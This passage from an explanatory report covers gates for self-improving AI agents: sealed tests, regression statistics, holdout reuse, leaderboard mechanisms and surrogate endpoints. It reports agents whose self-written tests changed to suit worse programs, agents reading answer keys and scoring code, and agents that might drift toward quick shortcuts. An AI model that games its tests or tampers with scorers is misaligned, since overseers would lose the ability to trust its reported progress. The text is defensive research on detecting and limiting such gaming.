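| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −16.2 | 6 |
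| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 310.0 | 3 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 110.0 | 3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 1,572.3 | 2 |

The six Pong programs lost every point, which gives the minimum score of −21 and is slightly worse than random play. Yet they scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on their own tests. Some agents never found a good way to play. Others found one but later overwrote it, and their tests changed to suit the new program. A gate can prevent the overwriting, but it can't help an agent that never found a good way to play.

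The most detailed comparison used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. It set SEAL against three rules that relied on the agent's own tests. The first let the agent change its tests only by making them stricter. The second required each candidate to beat a trivial program. The third was a gate that worked like SEAL, keeping the old state after a rejection, but used the agent's own tests. The table gives the average final score over three runs.

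| Model | No protection | Stricter tests only | Beat a trivial program | Gate on own tests | SEAL | SEAL, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
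| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL did better than no protection with all six models. The first two rules on self-written tests each did worse than no protection with four of the six. Neither rule compares the candidate with the version in use. Stricter tests may still cover only easy situations, and a program can beat a trivial rival while playing much worse than its predecessor.

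In the last column, the system also showed the agent the sealed scores after a rejection. No model did better with this information and five did worse, which supports keeping the scores secret. Even with the scores revealed, the gate beat no protection with five of the six models.

Three runs per entry are too few to show whether the smaller differences are real. Doubao's best and worst runs under SEAL were 52 points apart, so its 16-point gain could easily be due to chance. Gemini's gain is much more convincing, because its three unprotected runs differed by less than two points and SEAL raised the average by 22.

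The researchers also compared results with SEAL and without any protection on Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, using four models. The final score with SEAL was higher in nine of the 12 comparisons, slightly lower in one and tied in two. In both ties, the Pong programs lost every point with or without the gate.

### How much of the gain came from the sealed test

The Breakout comparison gave some conditions more proposals than others, so part of the gain might have come from extra search. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a pilot with four models and the same number of proposals in each condition. The table shows the averages.

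| | No protection | Gate on own tests | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Loss between best and final score | 6.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Candidates rejected | 0 | 4 | 6.8 |

All three conditions reached similar peaks, so the gates helped mainly by preventing the agent from overwriting good programs. The gate that used self-written tests achieved about four-fifths of SEAL's gain, and with DeepSeek it finished slightly ahead. This suggests that much of the benefit came from keeping the old version after a rejection, even when the new one was rejected for poor reasons. The pilot therefore supports a sealed test less strongly than the main table does.

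The two sets of results also differ on how well the simpler gate works. With GPT-5.5, the gate on self-written tests averaged 7.2 in the main comparison and 19.9 in the pilot. With MiniMax, it rejected nothing in the pilot and ended at 1.6. An operator could reasonably start with whole-state rollback, which takes few resources, but shouldn't count on the agent's own tests to trigger it.

### When the sealed test prefers the worse version

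A sealed test is still a proxy. In a longer run with DeepSeek, SEAL accepted two early candidates. The second raised the sealed score from 12.7 to 14.2, but the program's performance in the hidden deployment evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The gate then rejected all 19 later candidates, which scored between 5.7 and 8.0 on the sealed test.

The gate prevented a larger fall, but it also kept a worse version after replacing the better one. An unprotected run of the same model fell from 17.6 to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, slightly below the 13.8 that SEAL kept. Some of the disagreement between the sealed test and the deployment evaluation may be noise, since both average a limited number of games. Allowing less slack would not have helped, because the candidate beat the incumbent on the sealed test.

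### Small permitted losses add up

SEAL compares each candidate only with the current incumbent, so its slack can accumulate like the small losses that guardrail metrics permit. With a slack of 5%, twenty accepted candidates in a row could each score 5% below the one before, leaving the last with about 36% of the original score (0.95²⁰). This is the worst case the rule permits, and a real loop would usually lose less because some changes improve the score. The paper's main text doesn't give the slack used in the experiments.

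The operator can avoid the compounding by comparing each change against a different version. Suppose the support agent resolves 64% of problems at first, improves to 80% and then begins to decline.

| Candidate must come within 5% of | Lowest rate permitted | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The current incumbent | No fixed floor, as it drops with each accepted loss | Losses compound |
| The starting version | 61% | The agent can lose nearly all it has gained |
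| The best accepted version so far | 76% | The bar is too high if the best score was lucky |

The best past version is usually the better reference, because comparing against it protects later gains as well as the starting level of performance. However, its recorded score is probably inflated, like the top score among 100 candidates. The operator can correct for this by rerunning that version on fresh cases alongside the candidate. Keeping the starting version as a second, fixed reference takes little extra work.

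Medical researchers call the same problem biocreep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by no more than a small margin. A slightly worse treatment can therefore pass and become the standard for the next trial (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates this with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original.

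That paper also warns that biocreep is more likely when patients in a trial switch treatments. If 10% of them switch, the two groups become more alike, and the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Something similar could happen in a self-improving loop if the candidate and the incumbent shared a memory file during the test. For migraine drugs, *A victim of its own progress* recommends basing the margin at least partly on the reference drug's original placebo-controlled trials. Similarly, an operator might keep the starting version for comparison.

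The maintainers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, met the same problem in January 2020, when a regression test showed that recent changes had made the program weaker. According to the commit message on Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020), they removed five merged patches, testing each removal separately and then all five together. The version without the patches won 1,079 games against the version with them, lost 964 and drew 5,786, a difference too small to detect in a few hundred games. The maintainers then decided to tighten the limits for accepting patches.

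Tolerated losses can accumulate even with a formal guarantee. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) treats each acceptance as a non-inferiority test and derives a lower bound on the loop's total gain, which subtracts the tolerated loss for every accepted round. With the paper's tolerance of ten percentage points, ten accepted changes could in theory lose a hundred points, so the bound guarantees little over a long run.

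Their gate did much better in practice than this worst case. They ran 30 rounds of self-improvement on two question-answering benchmarks and one coding benchmark, with two models and five runs for each combination. Under a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate with a higher validation score, 45.59% of the accepted changes did not improve performance on separate test tasks. Their gate reduced this share to 2.78% and cut the average largest drop between accepted versions from about 5 points to 0.05.

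The final results were closer than one might expect from those figures. Averaged over the six combinations, the greedy gate gained 23.6 points and the paper's gate gained 24.8. The greedy gate accepted many harmful changes, but it also accepted a larger share of the useful ones. It would probably do worse where useful changes were rare or a temporary decline did serious harm.

### A rising score under a time limit

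*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that a loop's true result can fall at every step even if the gate allows no slack and makes no measurement errors. A time limit on the test is enough to make this possible when the true result has no time limit.

Their Proposition 2 uses an even number of tasks, 2k. The first program can solve all of them, but none within the time limit. Each update makes the program fast on one task and unable to solve another. With ten tasks, the scores change as follows.

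| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

To prove the general case, Moser and colleagues define program i to answer the first i of 2k tasks correctly and immediately, the last i wrongly, and the rest correctly but only after the time limit. Its timed score is therefore i, and its true score is i + (2k − 2i) = 2k − i. Each update raises the timed score by one and lowers the true score by one, so after k updates the timed score has risen from 0 to k and the true score has fallen from 2k to k.

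A gate that accepts only strict improvements in the timed score would accept every update. Comparing candidates with the best past version wouldn't help, because each new program has the best timed score so far. Moser and colleagues built the sequence by hand, so the result doesn't show how often real loops drift this way. But the drift can happen without deception, and a system could plausibly trade slow, careful work for quick answers. If the support agent's sealed test ended each case after five minutes, the agent might learn to offer an immediate voucher instead of tracing a parcel.

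Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the limit fixed in ordinary rounds, for speed, and occasionally re-evaluating with a higher one. In the example, a test with enough time for the slow answers would reveal the loss at once. Once a month, the support operator could give both the latest and the starting version an hour per case. Similarly, rechecking some cases for renewed contact after 30 days, beyond the usual seven-day window, would catch an agent that had learned to tell customers to wait ten days.

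The larger test must compare the latest version with an old one, because small losses could again pass unnoticed if it compared only consecutive versions. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast such drift can grow when the system that proposes changes adapts to the re-evaluation schedule, so it seems wise to hide the schedule from it.

### How many tasks a regression test needs

All of these comparisons require a test large enough to detect the losses that matter. Suppose the incumbent solves 70% of cases and the operator wants to catch a candidate that solves 65%. The operator accepts a 5% chance of rejecting a candidate that is really just as good, and wants an 80% chance of catching the five-point fall. If each version gets its own random cases, the number required for each is

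n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,080.

The first two numbers come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80%. The middle bracket is the combined variance of one result from each version. The last term is the square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many cases.

A gate that relies on a small test often makes the wrong decision. With 50 cases for each version and a slack of 3.5 points, it would accept about 44% of candidates whose true score is five points lower than that of the version in use, and reject about 35% of candidates that are just as good. With 1,080 cases, these error rates fall to about 23% and 4%.

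Running both versions on the same cases can greatly reduce the number of cases needed. With separate samples, one version may happen to get more easy cases, which adds noise. In a paired test, only the cases on which the versions disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on a share s of cases, the variance in the formula becomes s − 0.05².

| Share of cases on which the versions disagree | Cases needed |
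|---|---|
| 44% (results unrelated) | 1,080 |
| 25% | 610 |
| 15% | 365 |
| 7% | 167 |

A candidate that changes one line of a prompt may well behave like the incumbent on most cases, so comparing the two versions case by case can greatly reduce the variance of the estimated difference between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this reduction "free" and recommends pairing wherever practicable. Randomness in a language model's outputs limits the reduction, since the same version may solve a case on one attempt and fail on the next.

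Repeating each case reduces this source of noise. In Miller's example, where the cases are evenly spread from very hard to very easy, attempting every case twice cuts the variance of a version's score by a third. Using twice as many different cases would halve it with the same amount of computing, so repeats are most useful when sealed cases are scarce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining paired comparisons with many repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller.

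Related cases provide less information than independent ones. When Miller accounted for questions that shared a passage in a reading benchmark, the standard error was about three times as large as the ordinary calculation gave. For the support agent, forty complaints about one carrier's strike may provide little more information than a handful of unrelated complaints.

### Counting what a change fixes and what it breaks

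Pairing also reveals losses that an average hides. An edit that fixes nine cases and breaks eight raises the number solved by one, so a greedy gate accepts it. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead counts wins (w), where only the edited version succeeds, and regressions (ℓ), where only the current one does. If neither version were better, wins and regressions would be equally likely. The gate therefore calculates the chance that a fair coin would give at least w heads in w + ℓ tosses. That chance is 36% for five wins and three regressions, which is weak evidence, and 0.4% for eight wins and no regressions.

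The gate can also give a regression more weight than a win, and it caps the share of previously solved cases that an edit may break. Wang and colleagues compared it with a greedy gate on five benchmarks with four models, and it had the higher final score in all 20 combinations. With DeepSeek-V4 on a mathematics benchmark, replacing the greedy gate with the new one cut the share of solved cases broken by accepted edits from 36.5% to 0% and raised the final score from 34.15 to 48.78. A stricter gate doesn't always slow progress, because a loop that breaks fewer solved cases has less to repair.

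As with guardrail metrics, allowing no new failures would reject many harmless changes by chance. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), which describes a self-editing agent for credit decisions, therefore lets a candidate fail on up to 0.5% of the cases that the current version answers correctly. The candidate must also reduce the type of error that prompted the change by a statistically significant amount.

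A gate can stop testing early when the evidence is already strong. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats the test as a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 each time only the candidate solves a case and by 0.5 each time only the incumbent does. It accepts the candidate when the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the cases run out first. Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. With one loss, the candidate needs ten wins.

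If a candidate is no better than the version in use, its stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds even though the gate checks the stake after every case. The guarantee covers one candidate at a time, so if the gate tests 100 such candidates, it may accept about five.

ZayxShawn tested the betting gate on small language models that edited their own prompts, using 40 reusable test problems. When no substantial improvement was available, a greedy gate accepted between 13 and 21 changes per run, and between 72% and 100% of these brought no gain on fresh problems. The betting gate accepted almost nothing. In another experiment, where a real gain was available, the betting gate improved accuracy by 14 points and the greedy gate by 18, although 17% of the changes the greedy gate accepted brought no gain.

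### Who bears the burden of proof

SEAL accepts a candidate unless it looks clearly worse, whereas the betting gate accepts one only if it looks clearly better. This matters most when the test is small, because weak evidence leads SEAL to accept and the betting gate to reject. Even with 1,080 cases, the gate in the earlier calculation accepts 20% of candidates with a five-point fall. With a sample of about the same size, the operator could instead require evidence that any fall is smaller than five points. The gate would then accept only 5% of candidates with a five-point fall, but it would wrongly reject 20% of candidates as good as the incumbent.

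*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets two conditions for accepting a change. The lower end of the confidence interval must exceed a minimum useful gain for at least one target measure, and it must stay above a small permitted loss for every protected measure. An operator who can't run enough test cases for this rule will get many inconclusive results, and the agent will change slowly.

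For the support agent, the nightly sealed test can use pairing, but the trial with real customers can't, because each customer brings a problem only once. Detecting a fall from 64% to 59% of problems resolved would take about 1,170 customers for each version. At 300 problems a day, the operator would need about eight days to enroll both groups and another seven to see who made contact again, so it couldn't run a live trial of every nightly draft. It could test two weeks' accepted drafts together, but if the combined version did worse, someone would have to remove the changes one at a time to find the cause, as Stockfish's maintainers did.

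## How repeated use weakens a hidden test

The support agent's nightly sealed test reuses the same cases because someone has to establish the right remedy and set up the simulated customer for each one. The agent never sees these cases, but each morning it learns whether the gate accepted its draft, and it uses that verdict when writing the next one. After enough nights, part of the score of the version in use may come from its fit to the particular cases in the test.

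Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, gives an extreme example. Suppose a hidden test is one task drawn at random from 100, and each of 100 candidates can solve only one task, different for each candidate. All the candidates are equally poor, and the first has a 1% chance of passing. Each failure rules out one task, so after 50 rejections the next candidate's chance is 2%, and after 99 the last candidate is certain to pass, although nobody has read the test. Lu concludes that a hidden test reused across proposals, as in SEAL, needs a separate argument that it remains valid when later proposals depend on earlier verdicts.

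Larger hidden tests stay reliable for longer, but ordinary work can still make them misleading. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 visible examples and 10,000 hidden ones. Each example had 10,000 measurements and a label chosen at random, so no rule could truly predict more than 50% of the labels. The analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 that were strongest in the visible set into a prediction rule. This rule appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the hidden examples. The analyst had built it in a common way, and only testing on a fresh set of examples showed that it did no better than chance.

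### Counting the possible histories

The same paper argues that the damage is limited. The argument starts with a single candidate chosen before anyone runs the test. The test has n tasks, each scored between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that the measured score differs from the true score by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

Now suppose the gate has given k accept-or-reject answers. There are at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. If the agent's next draft depends on the test only through these answers, there are also at most 2ᵏ possible next drafts. The chance that the test misjudges at least one of them by ε or more is at most 2ᵏ × 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to d and solving for ε gives

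ε = √[(k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n)].

The next draft's measured score lies within ε of its true score with probability at least 1 − d. The table gives ε for 1,000 tasks and d = 0.05.

| Answers already given | Any sequence of answers | At most five acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 10 | 0.073 | 0.071 |
| 30 | 0.111 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.191 | 0.105 |
| 365 | 0.358 | 0.119 |

After 100 nights, a draft that scores 75% on the test could have a true score as low as 56%. The bound on this gap doubles for the difference between two versions, because either version can do better on a given task. Keeping ε, the bound for a single score, at 0.05 takes about 740 tasks for one fixed candidate and 14,600 after 100 answers.

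The last column is lower because a gate that rarely accepts gives more predictable answers. Only about 79 million sequences of 100 answers contain five or fewer acceptances, compared with about 10³⁰ sequences in all. Extending the guarantee from the last draft to every draft raises 0.105 to 0.11. The guarantee requires the operator to set the limit beforehand and retire the test at the fifth acceptance, so finding afterwards that there were only five isn't enough.

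If the gate revealed exact scores, each answer could take 1,001 values instead of two and carry about as much information as ten one-bit answers. The bound after 100 answers would be 0.59. This leakage may be one reason no model in the SEAL experiments did better when it could see its sealed scores.

The bound assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from the work the agent will do later. Forty complaints about one carrier's strike, for example, are not independent. The bound also assumes that the agent has no other source of information about the test. This assumption fails if the agent keeps a memory of the sealed cases it has just worked on, or if the tasks were in a language model's original training data.

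Even when the assumptions hold, the bound describes a worst case, in which the agent extracts as much as possible from every answer. In the simulation by Dwork and colleagues, the analyst's checks amounted to 10,000 one-bit answers about 10,000 hidden examples. The bound for that case is 0.59, but the actual error was about 0.13. An agent that drafts changes in response to what customers wrote would probably exploit the test less efficiently than the analyst did. But selecting drafts by their test results would still favour those that happen to suit the hidden cases.

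### Giving less informative answers

The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues call Thresholdout, lets a developer ask many questions of a hidden set by answering most of them from a visible one. For the support agent it would work as follows:

1. The agent submits a version, and the system scores it on both the visible practice cases and the sealed cases.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, the system returns the visible score. The agent learns only that the two are close.
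3. If they differ by more, the system returns the sealed score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the system stops answering.

The system also adds noise to the threshold so that its answers don't depend heavily on any one sealed case. This technique comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member.

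The method suits a developer whose visible scores are usually accurate, because an answer uses some of the budget only when the visible score was misleading. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, but the method can handle only about as many misleading scores as the square of the number of hidden examples. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes this as the method's main limit.

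The formal guarantee requires a very large hidden test. If an operator wants answers to 100 questions, all accurate to within 0.1 with 95% probability, and sets a budget of five, the theorem's constants require about 6.9 million hidden cases. A gate that only accepts or rejects, and stops after five acceptances, needs about 1,240 cases for the same accuracy, but it never reports a score. Dwork and colleagues don't intend their theoretical settings for direct use. With much looser settings, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result in their simulation, and it still found a good predictor when 20 of the measurements were related to the label.

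*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a mechanism for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and watch their position on a public leaderboard. The mechanism keeps each team's best published score. If a new entry beats that score by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the old score stays, and the team doesn't learn how close it came.

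This limits the leak because the published score can't rise very often. With a step and margin of five points, it can rise at most about 20 times, however many entries a team submits. If an operator used the same rule to accept or reject drafts of a support agent that resolves 64% of the sealed cases, it could accept at most seven drafts before the score reached 99%. The drawback is that the rule also rejects small improvements. If most useful edits to the agent's prompt add half a point, it will reject nearly all of them.

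Blum and Hardt report that the Ladder withstood practical attacks and gave useful rankings on real competition entries. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) derives how many hidden examples the Ladder needs. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number grows with M/ε³, where M is the number of accounts a participant holds and ε is the error. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many examples. An operator who runs four lines of the agent in parallel, each with its own record, is like a participant with four accounts and needs about four times as many examples as with one line.

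### Replacing the tasks

The most direct remedy is to draw new tasks for every draft, because earlier verdicts then carry no information about later tasks. With 1,000 new tasks per draft, there is a 95% probability that the measured scores of 100 drafts will all lie within 0.064 of the true scores, instead of within 0.19 with a reused test. But the operator has to prepare 100,000 tasks.

Lu gives a rule for using fresh tasks in a gate. Both versions attempt the same m new tasks, and the gate accepts the candidate only if its average lead exceeds

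τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) / m).

Here τ is the smallest gain worth having, b allows for differences between the test and real use, and δ is the permitted chance of a false acceptance for each draft. These chances add up over all the drafts tested, including rejected ones. To keep the chance of any false acceptance in 100 drafts below 5%, the operator can set δ to 0.0005. With 1,000 tasks, a candidate then needs a lead of more than 12.3 points even if τ and b are zero. The rule is this strict because it assumes the largest possible variation between the two versions. Paired tests that use the share of cases on which the versions actually disagree can require a smaller lead.

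Fresh tasks don't help with the term b. If every test case favours quick vouchers over traced parcels, more cases only make the operator more confident in the wrong answer. The operator has to estimate b by comparing test results with what happened to real customers.

Rotating blocks of test cases is a compromise that requires fewer resources. The operator uses one block of 1,000 cases for ten nights, then retires it and starts a new one. The count of answers restarts with each block, so ε never exceeds 0.073. The operator must retest the incumbent on each new block. The agent can practice on the retired cases.

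Over 100 nights, rotation uses 10,000 cases. A single test containing all 10,000 would have a slightly lower bound, 0.060, after 100 answers. But with rotation, each nightly test costs a tenth as much to run, and the newer blocks can include new products and policies. The support desk receives about 3,000 problems in ten days, which is enough for a new block. The main expense is the staff time to determine the right remedy for each case.

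An operator can also set aside a final test and use it only once, after the loop has finished. Its error stays at 0.043 because no earlier decision depended on it. However, this test can't guide the search, and if the operator dislikes the result and restarts the loop with different settings, information from the test has begun to leak into the search, as with any reused test. If the loop never finishes, the operator needs a series of these tests, perhaps one each quarter, to compare the current version with the starting version.

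### Limiting what the agent can become

Another approach counts the versions the agent could reach instead of the answers it has received. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proposes a rule with two gates. The first accepts a candidate only if its error rate on the hidden validation tasks is at least 2ε + τ lower than the current version's. The second requires the candidate to belong to a family of limited capacity, which the operator fixed before seeing the validation tasks.

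Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of examples for which the members of the family can, between them, produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. A high-capacity family can fit the validation tasks by memorising them. If the capacity is K, the operator can choose an ε of roughly √(K/n) that holds for every member of the family at once, regardless of how the agent found its candidate or how many answers it received. The margin of 2ε covers the possible errors in both versions' scores, so each accepted change lowers the true error rate by at least τ. An agent that starts with an error rate of 36% and has to improve by at least two percentage points each time can make at most 18 accepted changes.

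If the support agent can only switch 20 prewritten prompt lines on or off, there are about a million possible versions. With 1,000 tasks, ε is 0.094 for all these versions together, however long the loop runs. The first gate would then require an improvement of about 19 points plus τ, or about six points plus τ with 10,000 tasks. But if the agent can write any 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, counting the possible texts gives an ε of 0.68 with 1,000 tasks, which is too large to be useful. For an agent that writes its own prompt, the bound based on the number of answers is usually much tighter.

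Wang and colleagues also prove that learning can work for every possible distribution of data only if capacity is limited. Their example is a learner that separates two classes with a polynomial and keeps raising its degree. Each increase can improve the fit to the current data, but without a cap the learner can eventually fit any pattern, including noise. A support agent's memory could have a similar effect if it grew every night without limit. The theorem concerns guarantees for the worst possible data, so it doesn't imply that such an agent would fail with ordinary customers.

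### The gaming budget of a sealed test

Some loops use the change in a test score as a training reward. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, calculate how much false progress such a reward can contain. Let E be a version's average loss, or prediction error, on a fixed sealed test. At each step the agent receives the old loss minus the new one, which is negative if it got worse. When these rewards are added up, all the intermediate values cancel:

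(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_T₋₁ − E_T) = E₀ − E_T.

The total reward depends only on the first and last versions. If the test's estimate of the true loss is off by at most Δ for every version the agent can reach, the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most 2Δ, with up to Δ from the first version and up to Δ from the last. This limit on gaming doesn't grow with the number of steps.

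The cancellation fails if the reward counts only gains. An agent that alternates between resolving 64% and 70% of cases would then earn six points in every cycle without improving overall. In the paper's experiments, a model that moved back and forth this way earned a reward of 1.42 when only gains counted, although its total with losses included was −0.07. An operator could make the same mistake on a progress chart by adding up the gains from accepted changes and leaving out the small drops that SEAL's slack permits.

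How well the budget works also depends on Δ, which can be large for a model that can memorise the test. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a test of 24 items, it appeared to improve by 2.39 while its true performance worsened by 1.50. They then tried an attack that used only the released scores, making 8,000 queries to a test of 200 items. The permitted excess, 2Δ, was 1.64. The table gives the average gap between apparent and true progress over 20 runs for each way of releasing the results.

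| How the system released results | Gap | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score every time | 3.24 | 20 of 20 |
| Score on a fresh subsample | 1.37 | 0 of 20 |
| Ladder | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| Rounded score | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |
| One release only | 0.00 | 0 of 20 |

The attack exceeded the limit in every run with up to 800 items, and in none with 3,200 or more. These runs used a simplified task in which the model predicts a single cell of a grid. Mittal and Gupta found that the attack stayed within the limit at full scale. The fresh subsamples left more than 40% of the original gap, so staying under the limit didn't make the scores accurate. The zeros for rounding are encouraging, but they come from one kind of attack, and Blum and Hardt describe limiting the precision of scores as a poorly understood heuristic.

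### Keeping the agent away from the scorer

These bounds cover only what leaks through the gate's answers. An agent that reads an answer key with 1,000 yes-or-no entries learns as much at once as 1,000 nightly verdicts could reveal. Agents have accessed answer keys and scoring code, including the stored answers in Wahi's loops. In its August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident, METR found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

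The scoring code therefore needs the same protection as the answers. Both should be kept on a separate system that the agent and its candidates can't read, change or query, and only the verdict should return to the loop. A candidate has to see the sealed tasks while it solves them, so the operator should test a temporary copy and delete that copy's memory and transcripts afterwards. Staff can leak information too. If an engineer studies the sealed cases that the agent failed and then suggests edits to its prompt, the next score will depend on the test in a way that counting verdicts doesn't capture.

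The agent must also be unable to weaken the gate. The two-gate guarantee depends on what Wang and colleagues call gate integrity: the program enforcing the rule stays fixed or changes only in ways that preserve the cap on capacity. If an agent may propose changes to that program, something else has to check them, and that check also needs protection. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. For the support desk, the simplest answer is to let only people change the gate, using an account that the agent can't access.

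## Measuring how well a cheap proxy predicts an expensive outcome

A live experiment on one draft takes the support operator about two weeks, so it would help to know when the proxy score alone is enough to judge a draft. To find out, the operator can compare how each past change affected the proxy with how it affected the outcome.

The four candidates from the earlier example changed the judge's average mark by +0.5, +0.1, +0.6 and −0.1, and the share of problems resolved by −3, +6, +9 and +3 percentage points. The correlation between the two sets of changes is 0.01. Four candidates are far too few to prove anything, but if a hundred showed the same pattern, the judge's mark would be useless for choosing between candidates, even if the judge graded each chat sensibly.

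### Effects across changes and agreement on single outputs

Operators usually validate a judge by checking its verdicts against people's. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a paper from Spotify, points out that this check tests something different from what a gate requires. The paper distinguishes four kinds of evidence about a proxy.

| What someone compares | What it can establish |
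|---|---|
| The judge's and people's verdicts on single replies | Whether the judge grades a reply correctly |
| Test scores and people's preferences across different models | Whether the test ranks whole models correctly |
| The proxy and the outcome for the same customer | Whether the proxy accounts for a change's effect on the outcome |
| Each change's effects on the proxy and on the outcome | Whether the proxy can pick out the changes that help |

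A self-improving loop needs the evidence in the last row. If the judge and the staff agree on 95% of chats, but most changes move the resolution rate by only one or two percentage points, how the judge scores the other 5% can determine which changes look good.

### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for the result that matters in a trial, such as death. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition: a test for any difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true endpoint. He turned this into two criteria,

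λ(t | S, x) = λ(t | S) and λ(t | S) ≠ λ(t),

where λ is the rate of the true endpoint at time t, S is the patient's surrogate history and x is the treatment. Once we know the surrogate history, the treatment must tell us nothing more about the patient's risk, and the surrogate itself must carry some information about that risk. For the support agent, customers whose chats got the same mark would have to be equally likely to have their problem solved under the old version and the new one. The criterion fails if a change affects customers by a route that the mark doesn't register. It is also hard to verify, according to Molenberghs (2002) and co-authors, who add that the criteria match Prentice's definition only for endpoints with two possible values.

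The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that improving a proxy can worsen the outcome. Heart attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death. *Preliminary report* (1989) explains that nobody knew whether drugs that suppress these beats would reduce the risk. The trial gave 755 patients one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 a placebo. It ended early, after an average follow-up of ten months. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that suppressing the beats with these drugs worsened survival. According to the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the risk of death was 2.5 times as high as with the placebo, and the risk of death from an irregular heartbeat was 3.6 times as high.

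Premature beats distinguished higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but a drug's effect on the beats didn't predict its effect on deaths. Similarly, chats with high marks may end in a solved problem more often than chats with low marks, but a change that raises the marks may still lead to fewer solved problems.

Schultzberg proves that a proxy can satisfy Prentice's criteria in every trial even though a gate can't use it to tell which changes improve the outcome. In his example, every change raises the proxy by one or two points and affects the outcome only through the proxy. But the link between the two varies from change to change, so half the changes raise the outcome by one point and half lower it by one, regardless of how much the proxy rose. Conversely, a proxy that measures individual customers with random error can fail the criteria even if every change moves it exactly as much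 as the outcome.

The operator therefore needs a collection of past changes. Medical statisticians use collections of trials in a similar way. *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect* (Baker, 2017) sets out criteria for when several earlier trials measured the same surrogate and true endpoint.

### Correcting for noise in both measurements

The operator has only estimates of a past change's true effects, based on a limited number of test cases and customers. Schultzberg illustrates this with a simple model of a support agent, where the outcome is the same seven-day resolution rate and the proxy is the share of test replies that the judge passes. All figures below are in percentage points.

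| | Effect on the proxy | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all changes | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the true effects | 2 | 0.3 |
| Standard error of each estimate | 1 | 0.3 |

The strength of the relationship is R², the share of the variance in true outcome effects that the true proxy effects account for. Schultzberg sets it at 0.6. Noise leaves the covariance of the two estimates unchanged on average, but it inflates both variances, from 4 to 4 + 1 and from 0.09 to 0.09 + 0.09. An operator who correlates the raw estimates therefore finds

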